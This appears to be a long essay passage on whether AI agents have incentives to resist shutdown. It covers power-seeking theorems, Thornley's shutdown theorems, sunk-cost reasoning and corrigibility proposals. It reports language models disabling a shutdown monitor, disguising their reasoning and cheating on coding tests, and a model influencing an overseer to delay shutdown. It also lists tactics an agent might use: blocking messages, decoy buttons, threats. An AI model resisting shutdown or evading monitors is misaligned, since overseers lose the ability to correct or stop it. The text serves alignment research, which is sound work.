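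None of the theorems includes progress. In a Markov decision process, past effort matters only if it has changed the current state. A modeller could represent a half-finished battery report as a state, but the theorems don't compare it with the state at the start of the project. Counting goals could also give a misleading answer about progress. At the start, the agent might be able to produce any of nine reports, but by the final week it might be able to produce only one. With γ near 1, the share of random goals that favour staying on would fall from 90% to 50%, yet an agent that wants that particular report would have as much reason to continue as before.

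### Do optimal agents resemble trained ones?

Turner and colleagues stress that their theorems concern optimal policies in fully observable environments. Real agents usually see only part of their surroundings, and training rarely finds the best policy. The POWER formula also measures what an agent could achieve with the best policy, even if the agent would never find that policy. By this standard, a person has the power to win the lottery, because some choice of ticket would win. The paper includes a variant of POWER that instead uses the best policy the agent knows.

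*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) answers part of this objection. It examines decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience. Many are retargetable, meaning that changing their goal or other settings can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another. Retargetability is enough to produce a tendency towards power, so the agent doesn't have to be optimal. Krakovna and Kramar use a theorem from this paper to obtain their *n*/(*n* + 1).

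Turner has since become more critical of the research. In May 2023, he added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a post that develops the theorems further. He stands by its narrow technical claims but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He mainly objects that reward functions are not goals, since they mostly serve to adjust the network during training. Retargetability doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to show which settings training can change and how they affect the agent's behaviour.

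### Are all the goals equally likely?

Even if trained agents do have goals, counting the possible goals doesn't show which ones training will produce. Thorstad gives the example of a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values gives a man who would rob her, but that doesn't show he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more swaps that favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more dangerous. Likewise, an agent may have learned to value shutdown for good reasons, however many rearrangements of its values would favour staying on.

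Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this, noting that some versions of a reward function may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones. Krakovna and Kramar go further by excluding goals that conflict with the agent's training, but they assume that training picks at random among the rest. They list this as a simplification, along with the assumption that the new situation is completely cut off from those the agent has seen.

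Thorstad rejects the random choice in a second paper. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. Current models learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them in new cases. An agent that has learned to honour requests to stop could likewise honour an unfamiliar one. Thorstad does accept the worry that training may include too few shutdown requests for the agent to learn from.

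The disagreement is about how strongly training favours one goal over another. Suppose a goal that leads an agent to accept shutdown has *n* swapped versions that lead it to avoid shutdown, and training makes the original goal *w* times as likely as each swapped version. The chance of getting an agent that avoids shutdown is then *n*/(*n* + *w*). With *n* = 4, this is 80% if *w* is 1 but only 10% if *w* is 36. Krakovna and Kramar assume that *w* is 1. Thorstad's examples suggest that it may be much higher, but they don't provide an estimate.

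### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects to how the theorems represent shutdown. Suppose designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and where it can do only harmless internal things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside. The theorems then imply that most goals favour entering it.

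If that conclusion is right, designers can easily fix the problem by teaching agents about Dreamland. If it is wrong, that is probably because a sensible agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do, which also casts doubt on the claim that most goals avoid a single off state.

The raw count is hard to defend against this objection. The sheep-counting states look irrelevant because almost any realistic goal would treat them alike, but that is a judgement about likely goals, which is not part of the theorems. A defender can use the same judgement to argue that states in the outside world differ in ways that matter to many goals, but that argument depends on what agents are likely to value rather than on the number of states.

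### Random desires without a strong bias

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and still finds only weak tendencies. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires concern complete ways the world could turn out. Each outcome has the same average desirability, with equal chances of falling above or below it, and how much Sia desires one outcome is independent of how much she desires another. In a one-off choice between two actions, such as shutting down and staying on, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

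This is consistent with the corridor example, where staying on leads to a later choice and the agent can pick its favourite room. For sequences of decisions, Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later, but he finds another towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with a guaranteed outcome is as good or bad as that outcome. The value of an action with four equally likely outcomes is the average of their values, which is typically half as far from the middle if the outcomes' desirability follows a bell curve. When there are three or more options, those whose values tend to be more extreme are more likely to come top.

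This second bias may work against survival. Gallow points out that keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life. In an online discussion of a draft, he wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. A longer future usually brings both more choices and more uncertainty, so on this account looking further ahead could bias random agents either toward survival or against it.

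Clark replies that the direction of the incentive follows from premises about persistence, without any assumption about how goals are distributed. That avoids the dispute over random desires, but Clark concedes that the size of the incentive is still an open question.

### A version that doesn't count states

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers the best general defence of the idea, partly in answer to an earlier paper by Thorstad. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. The agent's goal gives each outcome a value. Tarsney allows any random process for choosing these values, provided it doesn't favour particular outcomes, rule out any range of values or make the agent indifferent to everything. The agent has more power in positions where it can bring about a wider range of lotteries,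 which are probability distributions over final outcomes.

Suppose one position offers every lottery that another does, and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the position with the extra lotteries. If that position also leaves room to improve on the other's lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival is typically such a position, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect anything and so has only one lottery left, which a surviving agent could usually get by doing nothing. This argument holds up better against Dreamland, since an agent that stays on can presumably count sheep too, as it could in Dreamland.

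Tarsney's result also provides a little information about how strong the incentive to seek power is. An agent whose position would improve in every direction would accept some risk of a bad outcome to get there, although the acceptable risk might be tiny. He leaves to future work the harder question of how likely a random agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure has bad consequences. He also notes that an agent might dislike power-seeking itself, in which case it would not be certain to choose the more powerful position.

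Most real choices involve trade-offs, and for these Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will do. For example, an agent might choose between two positions that each give it some control over four possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first position, which has an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which has an expected value of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position more agents choose therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common.

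Tarsney expects the theory to predict more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal, and less in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other opportunities. Since his framework assigns value only to final outcomes and has no discount factor, it supports a general reason to survive but no claim that this reason is stronger for a more patient agent.

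## Will a more patient agent pay more to avoid shutdown?

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents that can interfere with their shutdown buttons. The first covers agents that can interfere without giving up any resources. In practice, interfering takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use to pursue its goal. The Third Theorem relates an agent's patience to how much of its goal it would sacrifice in order to interfere.

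### The Third Theorem

Thornley measures how far the agent achieves its goal at each step with a number called a utility, and describes a whole course of events as a list of utilities. In ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, the agent gets 6 at the first step and 2 at the second, then shuts down permanently when someone presses the button at the third. Because the list ends at shutdown, the theorem covers cancellations but not pauses.

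It makes four general assumptions about the agent's preferences:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Pareto Indifference: the agent is indifferent between two courses of events that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
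- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.

The theorem also assumes some patience. Let *i* be the utility at an earlier step, *j* the utility at a later step, and **a**, **b** and **c** the stretches before, between and after them, which stay the same. An agent is minimally patient if, in at least one case, it ranks three courses of events in this order, from best to worst:

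1. ⟨**a**, *i* − *e*, **b**, *j* + *ke*, **c**⟩
2. ⟨**a**, *i*, **b**, *j*, **c**⟩
3. ⟨**a**, *i* + *e*, **b**, *j* − *le*, **c**⟩

So the agent would give up an amount *e* early to gain *ke* later, and would refuse an extra *e* early if that meant losing *le* later. The more patient the agent is, the smaller *k* and *l* can be. For an agent with discount factor γ and *n* steps between the two dates, both must exceed 1/γ<sup>*n*</sup>. Over 28 daily steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 must therefore gain more than about 19 times what it gives up, while one with γ = 0.99 needs only about 1.3 times.

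The proof compares these three courses of events with a fourth, in which shutdown comes at the later step. Suppose an agent counts useful simulation results, with *e* = 2 and *k* = *l* = 1.5:

| Course of events | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 8 |
| Carry on | 5 | 5 |
| Rush | 7 | 2 |
| Stop | 5 | shutdown |

A patient enough agent prefers Invest to Carry on, and Carry on to Rush. By Completeness, it either prefers one of Carry on and Stop to the other or is indifferent between them. If it prefers Carry on to Stop, then by Transitivity it also prefers Invest to Stop, so it would accept 3 results instead of 5 at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second. If it prefers Stop to Carry on, then it also prefers Stop to Rush, so it would accept 5 results instead of 7 to shut down. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

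The same reasoning applies to every trade the agent is patient enough to make. If the later gain stays fixed, a more patient agent will sacrifice more for it. An agent with γ = 0.7 would give up at most 2.1 results at the first step to get the 3 extra results at the second, while an agent with γ = 0.99 would give up at most 2.97.

However, an agent that makes a sacrifice to choose Invest over Stop not only stays on but also gets a better second step than it would have under Carry on. If it only barely prefers Carry on to Stop, it makes nearly all of that sacrifice for the better second step. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show how much the agent would sacrifice just to stay on.

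### 50 facts today or 101 tomorrow

With one more assumption, Thornley's main example does give an amount that an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. The agent's job is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today, even if someone shuts it down right afterwards. Thornley also assumes that the agent values a last day without discoveries the same as being off that day. Finding 50 facts today and none tomorrow is then as good to the agent as finding 50 today and being shut down before tomorrow. Since it prefers the 101 facts to the first option, it must also prefer them to the second, so it would give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent the shutdown.

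This doesn't take much patience, since any discount factor γ above about 0.495 is enough. To avoid shutdown, an agent with γ = 0.9 would forgo up to 90 facts, and one with γ = 0.99 would forgo up to 99.

The assumption about the last day also determines whether the agent tries to avoid shutdown or cause it. Without that assumption, patience could just as well make the agent sacrifice points to cause its own shutdown. Suppose it expects to lose 10 points tomorrow if it stays on, and counts being off as zero. It would then sacrifice up to 9 points today to be off by tomorrow if γ is 0.9, and up to 9.9 points if γ is 0.99. Thornley treats this as a failure too, because the agent should leave the button to the humans.

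An agent willing to give up 50 facts to avoid shutdown will resist only if it can interfere by sacrificing fewer than 50. The example also assumes that interfering is certain to prevent shutdown. If it only lowers the chance of shutdown from 100% to 50%, even a perfectly patient agent would give up no more than 50 facts.

Thorstad objects that results of this kind describe the wrong preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to stay on until someone asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down. Thorstad is objecting to Thornley's First Theorem, but his point is also relevant to the Third. An agent that cares about disobedience in its own right violates Pareto Indifference unless its utilities already include that concern. If they do, the Third Theorem still applies, and disobedience becomes another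 disadvantage that a patient agent may accept to avoid shutdown.

### Making the agent impatient

Since the result depends on patience, one remedy is to train agents on rewards that shrink with delay. Thornley finds this promising but expects any degree of impatience to make agents somewhat less useful. In the extreme case, an agent that looks only one step ahead would appear to us to flail wildly, because every action starts a new step.

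The battery project shows why this drawback of impatience is hard to avoid. Suppose the report is worth 100 points in 28 days, and preventing an otherwise certain cancellation requires a sacrifice of at least 10 points today. An agent with γ = 0.92 would not make that sacrifice, because it values the future report at just under 10 points today. But it would also refuse to put 10 points' worth of effort today into a better experiment that added 100 points to the report. Impatience discourages both equally because each gives up something now for a later gain. Impatience also does less to discourage the agent from preventing cancellation as the report gets closer. With ten days to go, the same agent would give up as much as 43 points to prevent it.

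Impatience should reduce an agent's usefulness least when its work splits into short tasks that each bring an immediate reward, such as a thousand separate mathematics problems. For long projects, the remedy's success depends on whether people can always make interfering with shutdown require a greater sacrifice than a useful agent would accept, which Thornley calls the key question.

### Training a dislike of interfering

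Developers could instead train the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that the dislike would be general enough. Suppose developers lower an agent's reward whenever it blocks someone's path to the button, until it reliably stops. It may have learned to avoid interfering in general, or only to avoid blocking people's paths. If it learned only the latter, it could still hide its behaviour, make threats, build a decoy button or ask another agent to block the real one. Training against each of these might produce only a longer list of specific dislikes, and a patient agent would be willing to give up a good deal to find a method that isn't on the list.

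*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent has to reach a target by crossing a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. If designers penalise the agent for refusing requests, its best plan is to detour to press the button first. If they instead reward it for accepting requests, it does best by triggering them on purpose. Designers could also penalise pressing the button in this small example, but in a real laboratory they could not list every way to block a shutdown request.

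Thornley's second doubt is whether the dislike would be strong enough. Even if it always held in training, it might give way when the agent finds an opportunity far bigger than any it has seen. Nobody can yet measure how strong such a dislike is, so developers couldn't tell in advance whether it would hold.

Thorstad thinks Thornley assumes too much here, because developers need to train this specific dislike only if the agent would otherwise ignore people's wishes. An agent can fall well short of doing everything we want without being that indifferent. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. His argument is more persuasive for catastrophes, his subject, than for everyday cancellations, because an agent that would never risk a disaster after an emphatic warning might still quietly delete an email to save its report.

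### Dropping Completeness

The proof of the Third Theorem requires the agent to rank Carry on against Stop, but an agent with incomplete preferences may not rank them. Lacking a ranking differs from being indifferent, because an indifferent agent would prefer either option if it were slightly improved. An agent without a ranking might have no preference between a short run with 50 facts and a long run with 101, and still have none if the long run offered 102.

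Thornley's Second Theorem shows why indifference isn't enough to keep an agent from interfering with its shutdown button. Suppose an agent can find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it may have a reason to interfere with the button.

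Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to prefer one course of events to another only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. When such an agent's choice fully determines whether its run is short or long, it picks at random, then does as well as it can in the time it has.

Picking at random between resisting and complying would be dangerous, but Thornley argues that real choices are different because the agent might be shut down early or late whatever it does, and its actions only change the odds. He compares this to a shop that gives away ice cream in a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Likewise, the agent won't pay to change the odds of an early shutdown, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

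In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can resist at a cost of one paperclip:

| Choice | Total if shutdown comes early | Total if shutdown comes late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its choices separately for each possible time of shutdown. It finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip than resisting in each case, so it allows shutdown.

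Such an agent can still be patient about its work. With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, under which the agent plans as if its actions can't change the probability of shutdown at any given time. It would pass up earning its user $1 now to earn them $3 at the next step. It could also plan a four-week project, but it wouldn't spend an afternoon of that time protecting the project from cancellation. If the proposal works, designers can make an agent patient without the willingness to make sacrifices to avoid shutdown that the Third Theorem links to patience.

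The rule has some odd consequences. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it stays on. Stealing makes shutdown 99% likely, while honest work makes it 1% likely. Honest work brings in $100 on average and stealing only $3, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing pays $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley replies that people could then shut it down and retrain it.

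A neutral agent may also resist shutdown. Suppose surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. Resisting is then better if shutdown comes late, and Neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley expects the agent to make only token attempts, since surviving with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

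Thorstad's main complaint is about lost performance. In a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button to add three more, an agent trained to pick at random between the two lengths would extend the game only half the time, however many coins the extra steps offered. The number of lost coins has no upper limit, though with two lengths the agent still collects at least half of what it could. Hudson adds that the agent can treat a tiny chance of staying on as if it were guaranteed. If shutdown is 99% likely before the next step, the $3 investment is worth 3 cents on average, but an agent that gives both lengths equal weight still chooses it over $1 now. Designers can set different weights in advance, but this helps only as far as they can predict the odds of shutdown.

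### A test on language models

An earlier paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, found that simple agents in small grid worlds could learn to choose randomly between run lengths and perform well at each length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended this to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In training, each model faced the same choice repeatedly, and its reward for picking a run length shrank the more often it had picked that length before. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run with 99.5% probability and Llama with 79%. After training, both probabilities were close to 50%.

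The main test in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used a kind of choice that was not in the models' training. In one case, a model drafts a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance of an early shutdown, which would leave a draft scoring 4, and a 40% chance of a later one, which would leave a draft scoring 9. The model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but this takes time and lowers both scores by 1. Doing so raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximises expected score would do it and a neutral one would not.

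Training lowered the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of cases in which paying was the likelier answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. How reassuring this is depends on how a developer turns probabilities into actions. A system that always takes the likelier answer would almost never pay. A system that samples its answers, with a 30% chance of paying at each of ten independent decisions, would have about a 97% chance of paying at least once.

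Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when a delay would have improved both scores, so it had learned something broader than Neutrality. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller model could gain time by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. All of these models chose from a list of options, which makes them much easier to train and test than an agent that can invent its own ways to resist.

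### Rewriting the goal

Hudson's remedy makes the agent completely impatient, so that it cares only about its immediate reward. Impatience usually makes an agent less useful, which the remedy tries to avoid by building long-run value into that reward. As soon as the agent chooses an action, it receives a reward equal to the action's predicted long-run value under its original goal, calculated as if it will refuse all updates. An "update" is any change to the agent's goal that people request through an approved channel, including shutdown. The agent can freely refuse updates, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent them in some other way, and it gets a small bonus if it accepts them.

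Suppose the battery agent expects 95 points from working on the report without interruption, or 90 if it first spends time blocking its supervisor's messages. With a bonus of 1 point, its rewards are:

| Action | Refuses updates | Accepts updates |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the report | 95 | 96 |
| Block messages, then work | 90 | 91 |

The agent does best by working and accepting any order to stop. Under the original goal, with an 80% chance of cancellation, this would have been worth only 19 points, and an ordinary bonus for obedience would have to make up the difference. Here a small bonus is always enough, because the prediction is the same whether the agent accepts or refuses. Making the original goal more patient changes the prediction but not the advantage of accepting.

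Hudson proves that the new goal leads to the same performance as the original until the first request for an update. The proof requires that the original goal assigns no value to its own preservation, and that outcomes depend on what the agent does, not on which goal it has. Blocking messages must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because otherwise blocking and not blocking would be equally good for it. An agent may still prevent a shutdown by accident, or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

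In two grid-world experiments, agents with the rewritten goal came closest to the intended behaviour. In the shutdown experiment, agents trained in other ways almost never behaved as intended. In the other experiment, a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the rewritten goal.

Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the rewritten goal in the prompt, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, which the original goal of passing the tests encouraged. Because only the prompt changed, the result may partly reflect how well these models follow instructions.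 Hudson expects training on the rewritten goal to make the behaviour more robust, but has not yet tested this on language models.

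## Does progress already made give an agent a reason to carry on?

After 21 days on the battery report, the laboratory's agent has 7 days of work left. The computing time it has used is sunk progress, while its simulation results may be progress at risk. Being close to the end can also strengthen the agent's reason to continue, even if the past work itself doesn't.

### Past costs and remaining costs

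The economics website Econlib gives the example of a company that has put $500 into a project that will probably return nothing, but where another $10 would very likely bring a net profit of $5. Spending the $10 makes sense because it earns 50%. The $500 doesn't affect the decision, which would be the same if the company had spent $5 or $5 million.

*Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) states the rule formally. An investor pays *c*<sub>1</sub> to start a project worth *X* when complete, then learns that finishing it costs *c*<sub>2</sub>. An investor who remembers *X* should finish whenever *c*<sub>2</sub> is no more than *X*, whatever *c*<sub>1</sub> was. If the report is worth 100 points and the last week subtracts 30, the agent should finish even if it has already lost 500, because finishing brings the total loss down to 430.

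*The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (Doody, 2020) describes someone who goes to the opera because they paid $100 for the ticket, but would have stayed at home if they had found the ticket in the street. This person honours sunk costs, since they would choose differently if they had not paid and everything else were the same. Doing so appears to violate the separability axiom of decision theory, which requires an agent at any point to choose as it would if it had started there with the same options. An experiment could test for this by giving a new agent the same goal, files and remaining work as the original. If the new agent would accept a cancellation and the original wouldn't, the progress already made may explain the difference.

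*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a similar 1991 experiment on mice by Maestripieri and Alleva. Mothers had cared for four or eight pups for eight days. The researchers removed four pups from some of the larger litters a few hours before putting a male intruder in the cage. Mothers who still had eight pups defended them most fiercely. Those with four were equally aggressive whether they had raised four or eight, so their defence depended on how many pups they had left rather than on the effort they had already put in.

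### Moving through one task

With a completion reward, an agent loses *R*γ<sup>*n*</sup> if its task is cancelled, where *n* is now the number of steps left. As the agent works, *n* falls and the reward gets closer. The table follows one 100-step task and, for comparison, includes a stream reward that ends on a fixed date.

| Steps left | Loss from cancellation, completion reward, γ = 0.99 | Value of removing a 1% standing risk, completion reward, γ = 1 | Loss from cancellation, stream reward, γ = 0.99 |
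|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% of *R* | 63% of *R* | 63.4*r* |
| 50 | 61% of *R* | 39% of *R* | 39.5*r* |
| 10 | 90% of *R* | 10% of *R* | 9.6*r* |
| 1 | 99% of *R* | 1% of *R* | 1.0*r* |

For a one-off threat to a completion reward, the agent's loss grows with progress because the reward is nearer. An agent that took over the project yesterday would therefore lose just as much as one that had worked on it from the start. If γ is 1, the agent loses *R* whenever the project is cancelled.

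Even without discounting, the loss from interruption can grow as the agent makes progress, because less work remains. If each day of work subtracts 2 points, a 100-point report is worth a net 44 points with 28 days left, 86 with 7 left and 98 with one left.

Progress also resolves uncertainty about whether the project will succeed. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* points out that some uncertainty about the time and effort a project needs goes away only as the work proceeds. Suppose the battery project has to pass a test each week for four weeks, with an 80% chance each time. The chance of a finished report is 41% at the start and 80% after the project passes three tests, so the expected loss from cancellation nearly doubles. But only 51% of such projects get that far. The rest have already failed by the final week, so the agent would lose nothing if they were cancelled. Comparing agents early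 and late in their tasks could therefore exaggerate the effect of progress if it leaves out the failed projects.

Roetzer's *Now Or Never* shows that, under certain conditions, a firm should become more willing to invest in a research project as its deadline approaches, in a last effort to win the reward. The firm is responding only to what it can still gain, though an observer might think it is honouring sunk costs.

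The incentive to remove a standing risk, by contrast, weakens as the agent advances, because fewer reviews remain. With discounting, however, the value of abolishing the reviews can rise before it falls. At γ = 0.99, it is highest with 69 steps left, so in a 500-step project it rises for the first 431 steps and then falls.

The best time to resist therefore depends on the threat. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 values its report at 100 points. It would gain from accepting a 20-point penalty to abolish the reviews only when between 33 and 127 steps remain. If the project is instead certain to be cancelled unless the agent accepts a 50-point penalty, the agent gains from accepting it only in the last 68 steps. With a stream reward that stops on a fixed date, such as payment for each customer question answered until the end of the year, the agent has the most to lose on the first day.

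Progress can also make cancellation less likely. A supervisor who compares costs and benefits has less reason to stop a project that needs one more day than one that needs four more weeks. People may also be reluctant to waste what they have spent. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to start building plants before opponents could challenge the licences, because nobody would then stop a project with a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground. They call that reasoning irrational, but an agent that expected it from its supervisor could protect a project by rushing through the expensive part.

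### What happens to the work

*Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* (2015) lists four things that can happen to a job when the machine running it fails. In RESUME, the job continues where it left off. In RESTART, it starts from scratch, and in CHECKPOINTING it goes back to the last saved point. In REPLACE, the machine abandons the job and takes a new one. Only REPLACE cancels the job. The other three pause it, but they differ greatly in how much progress they put at risk.

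Suppose interruptions arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and each one sends the agent back to the beginning of a task that needs *T* hours of unbroken work. The chance of getting through a whole attempt is e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>, so on average the agent suffers e<sup>λ*T*</sup> − 1 interruptions before it succeeds. Since one interruption comes for every 1/λ hours of running, the expected total time is

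(e<sup>λ*T*</sup> − 1)/λ

The table uses λ = 0.01, or one interruption per 100 hours on average, and assumes that restarting and saving take no time.

| Hours of work needed | Expected hours if every interruption forces a restart | Expected hours if the agent saves its work every 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 172 | 105 |
| 500 | about 14,700 | 526 |

Restarts add little time to the 10-hour task, but they make the 500-hour task take nearly thirty times as long as it would without them. If a failure is detected only at the end of an attempt, every failed attempt takes the full *T* hours and the expected total is *T*e<sup>λ*T*</sup>, or 272 hours for the 100-hour task. *Energy-aware checkpointing of divisible tasks with soft or hard deadlines* (2013) uses a formula of this kind.

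An agent may not know how long its task will take, which makes restarts worse. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (2007) shows that when task lengths vary at random, the expected time can be infinite even though every task eventually finishes. If task lengths are exponentially distributed, the expected time is infinite when the average task is at least as long as the average gap between interruptions. This is because a few very long tasks need so many attempts that they make the average infinite.

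The restart formula also gives the average delay from a single interruption. If the agent has worked for *x* hours since the beginning, it will need (e<sup>λ*x*</sup> − 1)/λ hours on average to get back to the same place. At λ = 0.01, that is 10.5 hours after 10 hours of work and 146 hours after 90. In this case, the work already done does give the agent more to lose, and the loss grows faster than the hours worked.

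Saving the work regularly prevents most of that loss. An agent that backs up its files every 10 hours never has more than 10 hours of progress at risk, and it can make these backups without resisting interruption.

A successor can also make cancelling the agent's own run nearly harmless, as Bostrom's point about copies suggests. Suppose the 100-point report is 7 days from completion and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per day. If a successor takes over after two days with all the files, the first agent loses 1.9 points. If the files are gone and the successor has to repeat all 28 days of work, the first agent loses 19 points. If nobody finishes the report, it loses 93 points.

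How much survives also depends on how the parts of a project depend on one another. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, calculates how many steps of a plan an agent must recheck when one step, chosen at random, breaks. For a plan of 100 steps, the number is 1 if the steps are independent, averages 5.5 if they form ten separate chains of ten, and averages 50.5 if each step depends on the one before. An interruption that takes away a single tool or dataset could therefore do far more harm to a long chain of experiments than to a hundred unrelated ones. These figures are worst cases, because an agent can sometimes swap in a substitute that leaves the later steps intact.

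### Can past effort matter for its own sake?

Some philosophers deny that people should always ignore sunk costs. Robert Nozick argued in 1993 that a tendency to honour them can help with self-control. Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a concert on Saturday but suspects they won't feel like it on the night. They can buy a ticket on Friday so that having spent the money will motivate them to go. The ticket may also convince a doubtful friend that they will turn up. Doody reports the philosopher David Steele's objection that this shows the tendency is useful to have without showing that the money spent is a good reason to go.

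The self-control argument applies only to an agent that expects its preferences to change. If an agent with a constant discount factor prefers a finished report on day 28 to a smaller reward on day 20, it will still prefer the report when day 20 arrives. Real agents may be less consistent and get distracted by side questions, but developers can give them a written plan to keep them on track and later withdraw it. A general attachment to past effort would be a worse tool, because it would remain when the developers told the agent to stop.

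The philosopher Thomas Kelly makes a stronger claim in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), arguing that a present action can be worth doing partly because it redeems something in the past. In an example quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), other people have made significant sacrifices for a valuable cause, and someone would prefer that those sacrifices not be in vain. Carrying on can affect whether the sacrifices lead to anything.

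In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen counts a past investment as sunk only if nothing the person can do will make a noteworthy difference to its value for them. His example is Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction and must choose between two equally good jobs. In one, he would help young people, many of whom have similar problems, and his worst years would become a source of insight. Kauppinen thinks this gives Jerry a reason to take that job, even if he would be just as happy in the other. But he agrees with economists that having paid for a concert ticket is no reason to go when a better concert is free.

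Kauppinen also points out that decision theory doesn't strictly forbid caring about the past. It requires only that preferences be coherent, and a person can coherently prefer a worse concert with the ticket used to a better one with the ticket wasted. Ruling this out requires a further principle about which preferences are reasonable. An artificial agent can also have coherent preferences that take the past into account. If its goal is only a finished report, 21 days of completed work add nothing to the loss from cancellation. If its goal also includes 1 point for every day of work that doesn't go to waste, it loses another 21 points when it is cancelled on day 21.

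Wanting a report doesn't imply the second goal, so someone would have to show that training had produced it. Kauppinen explains why redemption matters by appealing to self-respect, pride and the good of a person who pursues aims over a lifetime, which are hard to attribute to an agent built to study batteries. An agent might more plausibly care about the effort of the people it works with, but a successor could redeem their work equally well, and the people themselves could decide to abandon it.

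It is also unclear which efforts deserve redeeming. In *Sunk Costs*, Brian Weatherson (2004) gives the example of Tony Clark, a baseball player whom the Boston Red Sox kept using long after it was clear he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. Kelly tends to speak of "sacrifices", and Weatherson thinks Kelly needs to explain why some sacrifices are worth honouring when an expensive signing is not. Without that explanation, an agent that tried to redeem all its past effort would have a reason to continue almost anything.

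### What past effort reveals

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) offer reasons to consider past costs that don't depend on valuing the past, such as the information those costs carry. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, they argue that the amount already spent is irrelevant only when the "hazard" is exactly constant. The hazard is the chance that the next bit of effort will complete an unfinished project.

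Suppose an agent is looking for the fault in a piece of software. If it has a 5% chance of finding the fault in each hour, the expected remaining search is 20 hours, however long it has already looked. If instead the fault is equally likely to be in any of 20 components, and each takes an hour to check, the expected remaining search falls from 10.5 hours at the start to 3 hours once the agent has ruled out 15 components. Past effort is a good sign in the second case because it leaves fewer components to check.

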